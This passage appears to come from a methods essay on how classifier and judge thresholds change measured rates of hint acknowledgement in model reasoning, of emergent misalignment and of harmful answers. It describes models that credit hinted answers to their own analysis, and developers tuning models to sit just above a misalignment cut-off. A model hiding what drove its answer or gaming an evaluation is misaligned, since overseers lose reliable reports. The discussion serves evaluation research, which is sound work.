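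Three classifiers gave different rates of acknowledgement for the same texts. A list of 38 word patterns found an acknowledgement in 74.4% of cases. Adding a panel of three language models to check the cases the patterns missed raised the rate to 82.6%. The rate was 69.7% with Claude Sonnet 4, which classified each text by whether the hint was a reason for the answer.

Each classifier answers yes or no, so there is no numerical cut-off to move. The boundary depends on what each classifier looks for. Suppose a model writes that the professor suggested B, and that after careful analysis it also arrives at B. The word patterns classify this as faithful because the model mentions the hint. Claude classifies it as unfaithful because the model presents its answer as the result of its own analysis. Hints of this kind make up a fifth of the cases but account for two thirds of the gap between the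 panel's rate and Claude's. Where the panel and Claude disagreed, the panel alone classified 883 cases as faithful, and Claude alone classified 2 as faithful.

Young considers both readings defensible, and the better one depends on the purpose. The model gave a different answer without the hint, so its claim of independent analysis is hard to believe, and Claude's reading seems closer to the question of whether stated reasoning reflects actual reasoning. But someone reading the text to find out what may have influenced a model needs only the mention of the hint.

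The choice of classifier also changes which model looks best. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 with the panel (98.9%) and seventh with Claude (68.3%), while OLMo-3.1-32B rises from ninth to third. An earlier study reported that DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged hints 39% of the time. In Young's version of the test, it did so 94.8% of the time according to the panel and 74.8% according to Claude. The two studies also used different prompts and model versions, so nobody can tell how much of the gap between them comes from the classifiers.

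Young had no human labels, but each model also answered every question without a hint, and these answers can serve as a control. A classifier that finds an acknowledgement of a hint in their reasoning must be wrong. This check would help with cases such as a model's remark that an answer fits "the expected format", which Claude classified as an implicit reference to a hint in the question's metadata. If models often write such things when there is no hint, the acknowledgement rate based on Claude's judgements is too high for this kind of hint. Claude's judgements on all 10,276 cases cost $48.99, so the extra check would be cheap.

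### What carries over from near-duplicates

The same questions apply to all four properties, but the answers differ:

| Property | Where the line lies | Who usually draws it | Possible controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-duplication | A similarity score or a number of edits | The researcher, or an earlier study | Texts the model never saw |
| Harmful answers | A grader's label or score | Whoever built the grader | Answers that people consider harmless |
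| Emergent misalignment | Alignment below 30 and coherence above 50 | Betley and others, whom later studies follow | The model before training, or after training on good answers |
| Faithful reasoning | The classifier's patterns or instructions | The researcher | The same questions without a hint |

Stating the purpose is at least as important for these properties as for copying, because whether parody is harmful and whether mentioning a hint is enough both depend on it. Human labels also work here, as long as the researcher publishes the rule the labellers followed. Controls work best when their status is a matter of fact, such as a publication date or the absence of a hint.

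Threshold curves carry over less well to alignment, because a judge's score has no fixed unit. Each step along a curve for copying has a plain meaning, such as one more changed word, which readers can check against the original even if they disagree about whether it matters. A step from 30 to 40 in alignment score may cover a large difference in behaviour for one judge and a small one for another. The curve still shows whether a conclusion depends on the cut-off, but readers need to see example answers at several scores before they can use it to choose a cut-off.

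### Should everyone use the same threshold?

The argument for a shared threshold is the same as for copying, that it makes results easier to compare and prevents anyone from picking a flattering number. The threshold doesn't have to be correct to do this. Three years is an arbitrary time to wait before counting surviving patients, but doctors can compare two treatments if both studies wait three years. Domingues and colleagues want their benchmark to become a shared standard, and the rankings they found also suggest that the exact numbers often matter little.

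A score of 30 depends on the judge, its instructions and how the researcher turns its output into a number, whereas a year is the same length in every hospital. Two studies can both use thresholds of 30 and 50 and report rates of 3.72% and 12.87% for the same answers. A standard would have to fix all of these details, and it would be hard to maintain. Domingues and colleagues had to rule out OpenAI's newer models as judges because these don't provide all the probabilities that a weighted score needs.

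Researchers may also take a conventional threshold from an earlier paper without asking whether the reasons for it apply to their own work, as happened when a minimum match of 50 tokens became 50 characters. Developers who know that only scores below 30 count can train a model until its worst answers score 31. Wallach and colleagues propose standardising the measurement process instead, so that every study states its definition and tests its validity, even if the numbers differ.

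As with copying, a common setting is useful for comparing models as long as the same judge scored them in the same way, but a low rate doesn't show that a model is safe. Gupta and colleagues also recommend treating misalignment rates as relative.

When comparing judges, researchers would do better to fix the false positive rate than the score, as the conformal test does for memorization. Suppose they share 1,000 answers that people have labelled harmless, and set each new judge's cut-off so that it flags 10 of them. The cut-off might be 30 for one judge and 22 for another, but both would wrongly flag about 1% of harmless answers of that kind. The judges could still differ in how many harmful answers they find, so the researchers would need a second set of answers, labelled harmful, to measure that. Two groups that disagree about whether parody is harmful would need separate sets of answers.
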